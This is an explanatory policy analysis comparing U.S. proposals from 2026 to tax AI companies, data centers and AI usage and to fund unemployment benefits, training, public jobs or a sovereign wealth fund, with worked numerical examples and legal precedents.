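Young graduates would have to rely on the service jobs, apprenticeships and training. Service jobs are the most obvious fit, since they offer a wage and a first entry on a résumé. But 100,000 places would cost about $5.5 billion a year and be enough for only about one in 40 of the Americans who turn 22 each year. Small-business support might help a few graduates, though most people that young have little money or experience to start a company with.

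A program modeled on Year Up could do more per person than a short course or an unconnected year of service, because an internship gives beginners the office experience that employers are no longer providing. It would need to teach new subjects and, like apprenticeships, it works only if employers are willing to take trainees. A firm that has stopped hiring junior analysts because software does their work may not want an apprentice analyst either, even with a subsidy.

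Senator Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) addresses the gap in unemployment insurance more directly. It has a separate title creating a "jobseeker allowance", a term Wyden and Senator Michael Bennet used in 2021 for weekly payments to jobless people whom regular insurance does not cover. Such an allowance would reach many more graduates than service jobs could, at a lower cost per person, but it would not give them work experience. Roll Call's summary of Kelly's bill includes nothing similar. If first-time jobseekers continue to bear most of the damage, Kelly could help more of them by capping benefits for high earners and spending the savings on an allowance or on more places in paid service.

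## Are these taxes a sound way to raise the money?

When a company replaces a worker with software, the federal government usually loses revenue. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts payroll taxes at about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income taxes at about 49 percent. Only a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, so about three-quarters of federal revenue depends on people's work.

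An unmarried office worker who earns $80,000 a year pays about $8,800 in federal income tax, and she and her employer together pay about $12,200 in payroll taxes, for a total of $21,000. If AI takes over her job, the employer saves about $86,000, including its share of the payroll tax. If it spends half of that on AI services and keeps the rest as profit, it owes about $9,000 in corporate income tax at the standard 21 percent rate. An AI developer that is losing money owes nothing on the half it receives. Until the worker finds another job, the Treasury collects less than half of what it did before.

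Another argument for taxing AI is that the tax could compensate the workers it displaces. If AI makes companies and their customers $10 billion better off and costs displaced workers $4 billion, the winners could repay the workers in full and still be $6 billion ahead. But they have no reason to do so without a tax. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a 2026 brief by Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), points out that the United States had no corporate or personal income tax when the Industrial Revolution enriched a few tycoons. Ramzanali adds that today's AI depends on decades of publicly funded research, and thinks AI has almost certainly cost the public more than it has raised in taxes.

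The large shift from wages to profits has not happened yet. Two critics of AI taxes, at research groups that generally favor lower taxes, emphasize this. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds labor's share of national income near its long-run average of 69 percent. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, a Tax Foundation article that criticizes Kelly's 2025 proposal, puts the share at around 70 percent since 1940.

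Even a large shift might not hurt the federal budget. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article by Gordon and Patel, describes a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that models several futures for AI. In all of them, AI lowers federal debt three decades from now, by 39 to 49 percent of the economy's annual output. Debt falls most when workers lose jobs and the gains go to the wealthy, because the economy grows enough to outweigh the lighter taxes on capital. This weakens the argument about lost revenue but not the one about compensation, because a healthier budget helps displaced workers only if Congress spends some of the money on them.

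Economists also disagree about whether the tax code already favors machines. Michel cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues that labor is taxed at around 25 percent, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. He objects that the gap mostly reflects timing, since companies can now deduct equipment at once, just as they deduct wages when they pay them. Wamhoff and colleagues reply with the example of a company that borrows to buy a $500,000 machine and repays the loan over ten years. Deducting the full price in the first year cuts its tax by $105,000. A company that pays a worker $50,000 a year saves only $10,500 a year. Michel's point holds for machines that companies buy with cash, but borrowing gives machines a tax advantage. Congress could reduce that advantage by limiting deductions for interest, without a separate tax on AI.

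### The trouble with taxing business inputs

Suppose a typist charges a clinic $100 to write up a day's notes, and an AI service charges $90. A $20 tax on the AI service raises its price to $110, so the clinic hires the typist. The government collects nothing, and the clinic spends $10 more for the same notes.

Taxes on business purchases can also pile up. In the next example, three companies each do $100 of work on an AI bookkeeping service, and each sale is taxed at 5 percent.

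| Seller | Price before tax | Tax | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $100.00 | $5.00 | $105.00 |
| Software company | $205.00 | $10.25 | $215.25 |
| Accounting firm | $315.25 | $15.76 | $331.01 |

The total tax is about $31. A single company that did all the work would owe $15, so the tax rewards companies for merging even if they work better apart.

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Michel and Albrecht, 2026) argues against taxing chips, data centers and computing power. Albrecht relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should tax what people finally consume rather than production. A tax on computing would raise costs for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection before anyone had bought a finished product.

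The objection that taxes pile up applies only partly to Kelly's AI-usage tax. The tax is charged once, when a model generates the data, and does not rise with the price at each later sale. But if three AI agents rewrite a 100-kilobyte document in turn, they generate 30 taxable units, compared with ten for a single agent. The clinic's problem applies in full, because any tax on AI use can lead a company to choose a more expensive method to avoid the tax.

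The extra $10 is a pure loss if the typist could quickly find equally useful work elsewhere. But if she would otherwise spend six months unemployed, keeping her job may be worth more than $10 to society. The Diamond-Mirrlees result also assumes that the government can tax consumption and profits well, but the United States has no general federal consumption tax.

The rate matters even more, because a low AI-usage tax would probably do little harm while a high one could do a lot. Albrecht notes that the economic waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 10 percent tax wastes about four times as much as a 5 percent tax. Muresianu compares AI taxes to a tax designed to slow the railroads in the nineteenth century. Congress did tax railroads' receipts at 2.5 percent from 1864 to help pay for the Civil War, and the network still grew from about 31,000 miles in 1860 to 53,000 in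 1870.

### Should businesses be exempt?

Korinek and Lockwood would avoid the problem by taxing AI only when consumers buy it. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a factory or laboratory would not pay tax on the AI it uses. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, supports the same exemption. Albrecht says this would amount to an ordinary sales tax, which he finds far less objectionable. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which sells AI to businesses, but the company had no role in the analysis.

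The exemption would suit Kelly's purpose poorly. A student who used AI for help with an essay would pay the tax, but a bank that replaced its call center with chatbots would not. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) instead suggest taxing companies' use of AI, because that use is what displaces workers. Kelly's tax seems closer to theirs, since Roll Call mentions no exemption for businesses.

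A consumer tax would also raise little. If 50 million Americans each spent $240 a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would bring in $1.2 billion. Taxing business spending as well would make the base much larger. Kelly's higher unemployment benefits might cost $27 billion in an ordinary year, by the earlier estimate, or about 2 percent of a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending. Michel calls even that base too small because a 100 percent tax on it would not cover the federal deficit, but Kelly does not propose to close the deficit.

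### Could companies move or hide their AI use?

Albrecht expects a tax on computing to push data centers to Canada or the Persian Gulf. Whether Kelly's tax would do this depends on where it applies. If it covers data that computers generate in the United States, a company could avoid it by serving Americans from Canada, with a barely noticeable delay. A company that kept its computers in the United States would owe tax even on its sales to Germans, while a rival with computers in Germany would not.

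If the tax instead covers data delivered to American users, companies can't avoid it by moving their computers abroad. Irwin and colleagues favor this approach because AI companies bill customers in a known place. The tax would treat American and foreign sellers alike if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could collect from companies with no American office. European countries already make foreign sellers of digital services register for value-added tax. Large AI companies would probably comply to keep their American customers, but a small foreign website running a free Chinese model might not. If only the largest companies owe the tax, small American firms could also sell access to such models tax-free.

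Companies could avoid buying AI by running models on their own computers. Faivre and Cen suggest adding a tax on data centers to cover this use, or keeping the rate low enough that few companies would do so.

Measuring the usage is a separate problem. Wamhoff and colleagues warn that a token tax relies on a measure that AI companies control. The 10-kilobyte unit that Leahey (2026) criticized mostly avoids this for text, but the IRS would still have to check how much data each company generated. Irwin and colleagues propose three steps:

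1. The cloud company that runs the model keeps its own count, which the tax authority compares with the developer's.
2. If the count is unreliable, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. As a last resort, auditors inspect the model and its records directly.

They concede that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps. The first step would also work poorly for Google, which runs its models in its own data centers and would be checking itself. Auditors could use a simpler test and compare the token counts on customers' bills with those reported to the IRS. A company that charges by the token has a reason to give customers a high count and the IRS a low one. This test would not work for free services, which have no bills.

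### What wartime taxes on excess profits achieved

In theory, a tax on excess profits is the least harmful of the three. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing economic rents, meaning returns above what it takes to make an investment worthwhile. If investors need a 10 percent return and a project earns 30 percent, a tax on part of the extra 20 points still leaves the investment worthwhile. Even critics of AI taxes accept this principle. Michel would tax unusually high returns at the same rate as wages, and Muresianu would focus the corporate income tax on them. Both would use the existing tax and apply the change to every industry.

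Risky industries complicate the theory. Suppose ten AI companies each invest $100 million, nine lose it all, and the tenth ends up with $1.1 billion. Together, their investors have made 10 percent, an ordinary return. But the tenth company has made $1 billion, of which $990 million exceeds a 10 percent return. A 20 percent tax on that excess would take $198 million and turn the group's gain into a loss of nearly 10 percent. The government could prevent this by refunding part of the failed companies' losses, but that would be expensive and hard to defend politically.

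The wartime taxes raised a great deal of money quickly. During the First World War, Congress taxed profits above roughly 7 to 9 percent of a company's invested capital. The tax brought in about $2.5 billion for 1918, more than three times all federal spending in 1916. For 1921 it brought in only about $335 million, because Congress had lowered the rates and a recession had cut profits. In the Second World War, a new version raised around $11 billion a year at its peak, roughly a quarter of federal revenue.

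High rates encouraged waste. At 95 percent, the top rate in the Second World War, a company that wasted $100 lost only $5 in after-tax profit. At 20 percent it would lose $80, so a moderate tax avoids most of this problem. Companies also filed tens of thousands of claims that the formula had set their normal profit too low, and some disputes lasted for years after the war.

Two differences make the wartime record less encouraging for Kelly. Those taxes covered companies in all industries, so nobody had to define an AI firm or separate AI profits from others. Faivre and Cen suggest that companies could put their AI work in a separate subsidiary, but the parent company could still shift profit out of the subsidiary by setting the prices it charges the parent. The wars also created profits that companies had not planned for, whereas AI investors are spending heavily now because they hope for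 large profits later.

A peacetime oil tax shows how uncertain the revenue could be. In 1980 Congress enacted a "windfall profit" tax, which was really an excise tax based on the price of oil. Officials expected it to raise about $393 billion over the following decade, but oil prices fell, and it had raised about $80 billion when Congress repealed it in 1988.

### Maryland's digital advertising tax

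Maryland's legislature enacted its tax in February 2021 by overriding the governor's veto. The rate depends on a company's worldwide revenue and rises from 7.5 to 10 percent at $15 billion. A company just below that threshold with $20 million of advertising revenue in Maryland owes $1.5 million. If slightly higher sales in Japan push it over the threshold, it owes Maryland $2 million. The tax raised much less than state officials had predicted.

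In October 2022 a county judge struck the tax down on three grounds:

- *The Internet Tax Freedom Act.* This federal law stops states from taxing online commerce more heavily than similar offline commerce. Maryland taxes online advertisements but not billboards or newspaper advertisements.
- *The Commerce Clause.* Courts read this part of the Constitution as limiting states' power to burden business in other states. Maryland's rates depend on sales elsewhere.
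- *The First Amendment.* The judge found that the tax singled out some speakers, partly because it exempts news organizations.

Maryland's highest court threw out that decision in May 2023, but only because the companies, subsidiaries of Comcast and Verizon, should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first. Other companies took their cases to the Maryland Tax Court. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that another provision, which barred companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge, violated the companies' freedom of speech.

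A federal tax would avoid the first two problems, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts only state and local governments, and the Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate business across state lines. The First Amendment would still apply. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers, and in 1987 it rejected an Arkansas sales tax that exempted magazines on certain subjects. Kelly's tax would be legally safer if it did not depend on the content of advertisements or websites and let companies show the tax on their bills. Companies that challenge a federal tax normally have to pay first and sue for a refund, so the AI Horizon Fund would receive money during a lawsuit but might have to return it.

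Austria shows that a national government can collect such a tax. It has charged large companies 5 percent of their online advertising revenue since 2020, and raised around €100 million in 2023.

The United States has objected strongly to taxes like Austria's. Irwin and colleagues cite U.S. threats of retaliatory tariffs as a precedent for how the country might respond to foreign token taxes. In 2021 the U.S. Trade Representative found that Austria's tax discriminated against American companies and criticized it for taxing revenue instead of income. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kelly's tax would not discriminate against foreign companies, but it would tax revenue, so the United States would find it harder to criticize other countries for doing the same. If Kelly's tax covered worldwide sales, Google could owe tax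 to both Austria and the United States on the same Austrian advertisement.

### Who would bear the cost?

In Senator Mark Kelly's collection of statements, the technologist Jason Goldman praises the bill because industry pays, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". But the taxed companies may recover the money through higher prices or lower wages. Economists use the term "tax incidence" for how the cost is ultimately divided.

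In a simple competitive market, more of a tax falls on whichever side, buyers or sellers, can less easily change its behavior. For example, if a 1 percent rise in price makes sellers offer 3 percent more and buyers want 1 percent less, buyers bear 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, of a small tax. AI sellers can add capacity fairly easily over a few years, so users would probably bear most of a usage tax in the long run. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* calls an AI excise tax regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer people. That is plausible for household subscriptions but less clear for business use, where the cost spreads across many products and some of it falls on owners.

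Advertisers may bear less of the tax than their bills suggest, because Google sells most advertisements by auction. Google adds a 5 percent fee to advertisements shown in Austria and a 2 percent fee to those shown in Britain, matching each country's tax. A bakery willing to spend $100 on a set of clicks can bid $95.24, which comes to $100 with a 5 percent fee. If other advertisers also lower their bids this way, Google bears the tax.

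The excess-profits tax would be the hardest for companies to pass on. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million of excess profit by charging $20 a month, and would earn $90 million by charging $22 because some customers would leave. A 20 percent tax would leave it with $80 million at the lower price and $72 million at the higher one, so it would still do best charging $20. Over time, the tax could reduce investment and therefore wages, as Michel warns of taxes on capital generally. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation assumes that workers eventually bear about a quarter of the ordinary corporate income tax. Their share of a well-designed excess-profits tax should be smaller, because such a tax exempts the normal return that investors require.

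### What are the taxes meant to achieve?

Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for choosing among AI taxes before deciding what they want to accomplish. The goal matters because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. Patel later wrote about AI taxes with Aparna Mathur in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

The conflict would be milder if Kelly's fund helped only people displaced by AI, because a tax that prevented job losses would also reduce the need for money. But his higher unemployment benefits may go to everyone who qualifies. The fund would then need steady revenue even if AI displaced nobody, so the taxes must be judged mainly on how well they raise money.

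| Tax | As a source of revenue | As a curb on harm | As redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital advertising | Good: a large and fairly steady base | Poor: little connection with AI or jobs | Fair: companies and advertisers share the cost |
| AI usage | Uncertain: depends on measurement and on who is exempt | Poor: the same charge for helpful and harmful uses | Weak: users probably bear most of it |
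| Excess profits | Potentially the largest, but volatile | Very poor: no direct effect on how companies use AI | Good: mostly falls on shareholders |

None of the three would do much to protect jobs. A hospital could generate the same amount of data whether it uses AI to help a nurse write notes faster or to replace a clerk. Taxing job losses directly would be difficult. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that hires fewer junior lawyers without laying anyone off. They also ask how such a tax would treat a new company that never employed people for the work.

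The advertising and excess-profits taxes would work reasonably well together. American online advertising revenue fell only about 3 percent in 2009, so the advertising tax could support the fund in a recession, while the excess-profits tax would bring in more if AI companies became very profitable. The AI-usage tax is the hardest of the three to justify. Its main advantage is reaching companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before they make a profit, but much of the money it raises would come from their customers.

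Gordon and Patel would prefer to tax income from capital more effectively in general, and ITEP's brief offers several ways to do it, including higher taxes on capital gains and on profits that companies report in tax havens. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that raising the corporate income tax rate by one percentage point would bring in about $14 billion a year. A two-point increase would roughly cover Kelly's higher benefits in an ordinary year, and the government wouldn't have to define AI or measure data in kilobytes. But the increase would also apply to companies outside the technology industry, such as grocery chains, and AI developers that lose money would still pay no corporate income tax.

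## How does the bill differ from other plans to tax AI?

Most rival plans center on one tax and one main use for the money, while Kelly's bill combines three taxes with unemployment benefits, training, paid service and help for small businesses. The plans differ most on whether the public should own part of the AI companies and whether large-scale help should wait until jobs have disappeared.

### Sanders: half of every large AI company

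Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress) on 18 June 2026. AI companies would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving half of each company to a sovereign wealth fund, which is a pool of investments that a government owns. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, leaving its existing owners with half of the company.

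The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. This definition goes well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the only targets Osmonbekov names. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* points out that it would also cover Nvidia, Dell and Tesla. A company such as Alphabet would have to split off its AI business, and the fund would take half of that business.

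A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent. The commission's representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. Kelly's council would oversee only the AI Horizon Fund and have no say in what AI companies do.

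*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Fortune (2026) confirms that the payment would be yearly, although Reason's headline describes it as monthly. The payment would not be automatic, because the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate the money each year.

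The cash may also be hard to find. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders expects it to come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. In 2025 Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all paid dividends of less than 1 percent of their share price, and Amazon paid none. At 1 percent, a $7 trillion fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Most companies could not raise their dividends to 5 percent either. A company worth 30 times its annual profit earns only 3.3 percent of its value a year, so it could not pay that much even if it stopped investing.

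The fund could make up the difference by selling shares. The bill's text states only that payments must not *require* a sale, although Roll Call reported that the bill would forbid selling. Selling would reduce the public's stake and voting power. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

### Casar: a tax on tokens to pay for public jobs

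Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. His bill would require large AI companies to pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and would increase as unemployment rises above that level.

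A company that sells all its tokens at market prices would always owe more under the revenue calculation. On $100 million in sales, it would owe $3 million, compared with $2 million under the token calculation. The token calculation matters when a company gives AI away. If a search engine's free answers would have cost users $100 million, the company would owe $2 million even though it sold nothing. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that using both measures would also stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

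Casar's tax is based on price, so it would add about 3 percent to the cost of both cheap and expensive models. Kelly's tax is based on kilobytes, so it would raise the cost of cheap models by a much larger percentage. Casar's bill also addresses open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. The bank would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That closes a large gap, but tax officials would have to determine why the bank had installed the model.

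The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of people in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, schools and charities to hire people for work such as child care, elder care and building houses. PolicyRisk lists 17 eligible fields and says the jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to existing federal training programs.

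In The American Prospect, Casar called for a commitment that AI will not leave Americans with a higher unemployment rate. Offsetting a rise of one percentage point would mean employing about 1.7 million people, or one percent of the labor force. If each job cost $80,000 a year with benefits and supervision, the total would be $136 billion a year. Even if the tax applied to all of the $1.4 trillion of AI spending mentioned earlier, the rate would have to be about 10 percent to raise that much. The opening rate of 3 percent would pay for roughly half a million jobs.

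### Wyden, Warner and Warren: taxing data centers

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has two complementary proposals. In August 2026 he published a white paper on data centers, and in October he released draft legislation and a separate draft bill for workers.

The data-center draft would tax operators' gross receipts and remove several tax breaks, including the immediate write-off for equipment. According to *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, the white paper suggested a rate in the "low single digits" and would exempt small operators and companies' ordinary IT departments. The three object that a 4 percent tax on sales could take 40 percent of an operator's profit, or 200 percent if its costs were high. Kelly's advertising tax could also take a large share of profit from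 companies with high costs.

Wyden's worker bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), it would also create "Transition Wages" for people displaced by AI while they study or retrain for better-paid jobs. These could support someone whose course lasts longer than the 26 weeks of benefits in Kelly's bill. But officials would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs because of AI, which Kelly's bill may not require.

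Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks under a new bill when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Blake wrote that Senate Democrats had introduced the bill, but the committee described the text as a draft in its release. Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren are co-sponsors.

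Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in July 2026. It would end the immediate write-off for data centers that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, unless the building has one of the two highest ratings for environmental design. Companies could still deduct the full cost of their equipment, but over several years. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, almost exactly the amount that Kelly's fund would start with. Most of the money would come early, with an estimated $6.9 billion in 2027 and slightly below zero from 2034, when companies would be claiming the deductions they had postponed. Lautz and colleagues don't describe any worker program that the money would support.

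Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use and invest the proceeds in workers, according to Osmonbekov. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. Salinas would spend the revenue on things such as housing and public lands, not on displaced workers.

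Energy use would be easier to measure than the AI usage Kelly's bill would tax, since utilities already meter electricity. But an energy tax would reward companies for using less power per task, without giving them any reason to keep workers.

### Helping workers without a new tax

Some members of both parties would rather pay employers to train people. The AI Workforce Training Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of AI training. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce Training Act* puts the maximum credit at $2,500 per employee a year, which an employer would reach by spending about $8,300 on an employee's training.

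The credit may be worth less than it looks. According to PolicyRisk, an employer could not also deduct the expenses it claims the credit for. A $5,000 course would earn a credit of $1,500, but an employer paying the 21 percent corporate rate saves $1,050 in tax by deducting the course. If it had to give up the whole deduction, it would gain only $450.

Employers would choose the courses, so the training would probably suit real jobs. But the credit would not help someone who had already lost a job or never found one, and general taxpayers would pay for it. Osmonbekov describes a bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, that would have the government track AI-related layoffs and study a rapid retraining program. It resembles Kelly's AI DATA Act more than his tax bill.

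### What have OpenAI and Anthropic proposed?

Leaders of both companies have supported sharing AI's gains in some form. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, the same as Casar's starting rate. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" even though it was not in his economic interest. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, a large share of workers would probably need long-term income support. He suggested funding it by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains taxes.

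OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. The Sanders bill quotes OpenAI's proposal, along with one from Anthropic for a sovereign wealth fund, as evidence that industry leaders support the idea. But supporting a fund does not mean agreeing to hand over half of a company's shares and their voting rights, and Sanders himself said he wanted to go further than Altman.

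Neither company answered Osmonbekov's questions about whether it backed the taxes and ownership plans before Congress. The 3 percent tax that Amodei supports would be far easier for investors to accept than the Sanders plan, so his support is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a higher rate.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | What it would tax | When money would start | Who would receive it | Does help depend on job losses? |
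|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI usage, excess profits | At once, from a $30 billion advance | Unemployed people, trainees, people in service jobs, small firms | Only for unemployment benefits |
| Sanders | AI companies' stock | When companies pay dividends and Congress votes to spend them | Everyone | No |
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | Once the tax begins, at low rates | People hired into public jobs, some trainees | No, but rates rise with unemployment |
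| Wyden | Data-center receipts | Once the tax begins | Unemployed and displaced workers | Yes, apart from a jobseeker allowance |
| Warner | Data centers, through slower write-offs | 2027, in the Tax Foundation's estimate | The general budget, apparently | No worker program |
| Warren | AI companies, partly by energy use | No date reported | Workers | Not specified |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | Nothing new | When employers claim the credit | Employers that train staff | No |
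| Amodei's suggestion | Revenue from AI models | No date proposed | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI's fund | Not specified | No date proposed | Every citizen | No |

### Cash, jobs or training?

An Arizona bookkeeper who earned $1,000 a week, lost her job to AI and spent six months out of work would get about $11,800 more under Kelly's bill than she would now. Sanders's plan would send her $1,000, the same amount her former boss would get. Casar's plan might offer her a full-time job with health insurance, if a local organization had won a grant. The Gottheimer and Lawler credit would have helped her only if her employer had trained her before she lost the job.

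Sending everyone $1,000 a year would cost about $350 billion. The same money would provide $70,000 for each of the roughly five million people who start collecting unemployment benefits in an ordinary year. Kelly's approach is therefore much better value for people who lose their jobs. But it misses many people a universal payment would reach, including freelancers and graduates who have never had a job. Universal payments can also be unreliable. The Sanders bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model, but by the bill's own figures, Alaska's payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

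Casar rejects the two usual alternatives to public jobs. He told the Times that a small basic income would be "dystopic" because Americans want to work, and that relying on training alone would be "like offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". The comparison works only if there are very few jobs to train for. While hospitals and electrical contractors are hiring, a good course can be cheaper than a public job and lead to higher pay. If AI eliminated millions of jobs at once, trained people would mostly compete with one another, and Casar would have the better argument.

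Kelly's service grants are a smaller version of Casar's program, with more emphasis on moving people into permanent careers. Some people support both bills. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and the former White House adviser Gene Sperling helped Casar announce his bill in August and praised Kelly's in September.

### A share of ownership or a share of revenue?

A tax on revenue raises money sooner, but public ownership could raise more if AI companies become very profitable. If a developer has sales of $10 billion and loses money, a 3 percent revenue tax would raise $300 million, while a public half share in the company would bring in no dividends. If ten years later the developer makes a profit of $20 billion on sales of $60 billion and pays out half that profit, the tax would raise $1.8 billion and the public's shares would bring in $5 billion.

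Kelly's excess-profits tax would collect part of a successful company's profits without public ownership. If a company earned $20 billion and $5 billion counted as a normal profit, a 20 percent tax on the remaining $15 billion would raise $3 billion. Congress could also change the tax rate later much more easily than it could return shares to their former owners.

Supporters of ownership also want control. Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists three things his bill would do, with the commission's power to block decisions that hurt Americans first and the payments last. Academics who say Sanders put their idea into practice wrote on LPE Project, a website for legal scholars of political economy, that they want the public to be "owners with a voice inside" the largest AI companies. A public owner could vote against releasing a dangerous model or replacing a whole department. Kelly's bill would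 tax companies but wouldn't give the public a vote on those decisions.

Reason objects that the fund's representatives could vote against a company's financial interests and so reduce the profits that the payments depend on. The conflict is real, but a public owner might reasonably accept lower dividends to prevent a disaster. The effect on investment is a more serious problem. Whenever a company sold new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company worth $9 billion raises $1 billion by selling new investors a 10 percent stake. Today the existing owners' stake would shrink by a tenth, from 100 percent to 90. Under the bill it would shrink by a fifth, from 50 percent to 40. Developers that lose money depend on selling shares, so this would affect them most.

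### Before jobs disappear or after?

Kelly's bill would start helping people as soon as the $30 billion was available, while Casar's tax would start small and grow with unemployment. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was planning two bills in February 2026, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). One would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits. The other would trigger an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters.

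Tying help to the unemployment rate saves money if the predicted job losses never happen. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in Casar's announcement that his tax would raise little revenue if Silicon Valley turned out to be wrong about AI replacing millions of workers. That is only partly true, because the tax depends on AI sales. Companies that sold a lot of AI to help people work faster would still owe 3 percent.

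A national trigger can miss concentrated job losses. If a million office workers lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. So far AI seems mainly to have reduced hiring of young people, many of whom may return to college or take worse jobs without counting as unemployed. A trigger of 8.5 percent would be especially slow, because the United States has reached that rate in only four periods since the Second World War: in the mid-1970s, in the early 1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020.

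A trigger also responds to recessions that have nothing to do with AI. This hardly matters for unemployment benefits, because people need money however they lost their jobs, but it matters more for Casar's tax, because AI companies would face higher rates after a banking crisis they had not caused.

If Kelly's taxes start early and AI displaces few people, they would mostly pay for ordinary unemployment and for training that people may not need. Combining the two approaches might work better than either alone. Training and a modest tax could start now, and the more expensive benefits could grow as unemployment rises. Wyden's extra weeks already work this way, and Kelly's 75 percent minimum could too.

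### The options Kelly left out

*34 Ways to Tax AI*, by Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, does not recommend any one tax, though Ramzanali endorsed Casar's bill in its press release. The paper sorts the taxes into six groups, and all three of Kelly's taxes resemble entries in the group covering AI companies and their products. Kelly's advertising tax is close to a digital services tax, his AI-usage tax to a token tax, and his excess-profits tax to a windfall profits tax.

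| Group | Options | Examples | Bills that use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Electricity tax, loss of federal tax breaks | Wyden, Warner, Salinas |
| Chips | 2 | Equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee | None described here |
| Data | 3 | Taxes on surveillance data and data brokers | None described here |
| AI companies and products | 10 | Revenue, token and windfall profits taxes, public ownership | Kelly, Casar, Sanders |
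| Automation | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax | None described here |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Value-added tax, higher taxes on companies or capital gains | None described here |

Most notably, the bill leaves out data centers, which were central to Kelly's 2025 roadmap, and capital gains, the form most AI wealth has taken so far.

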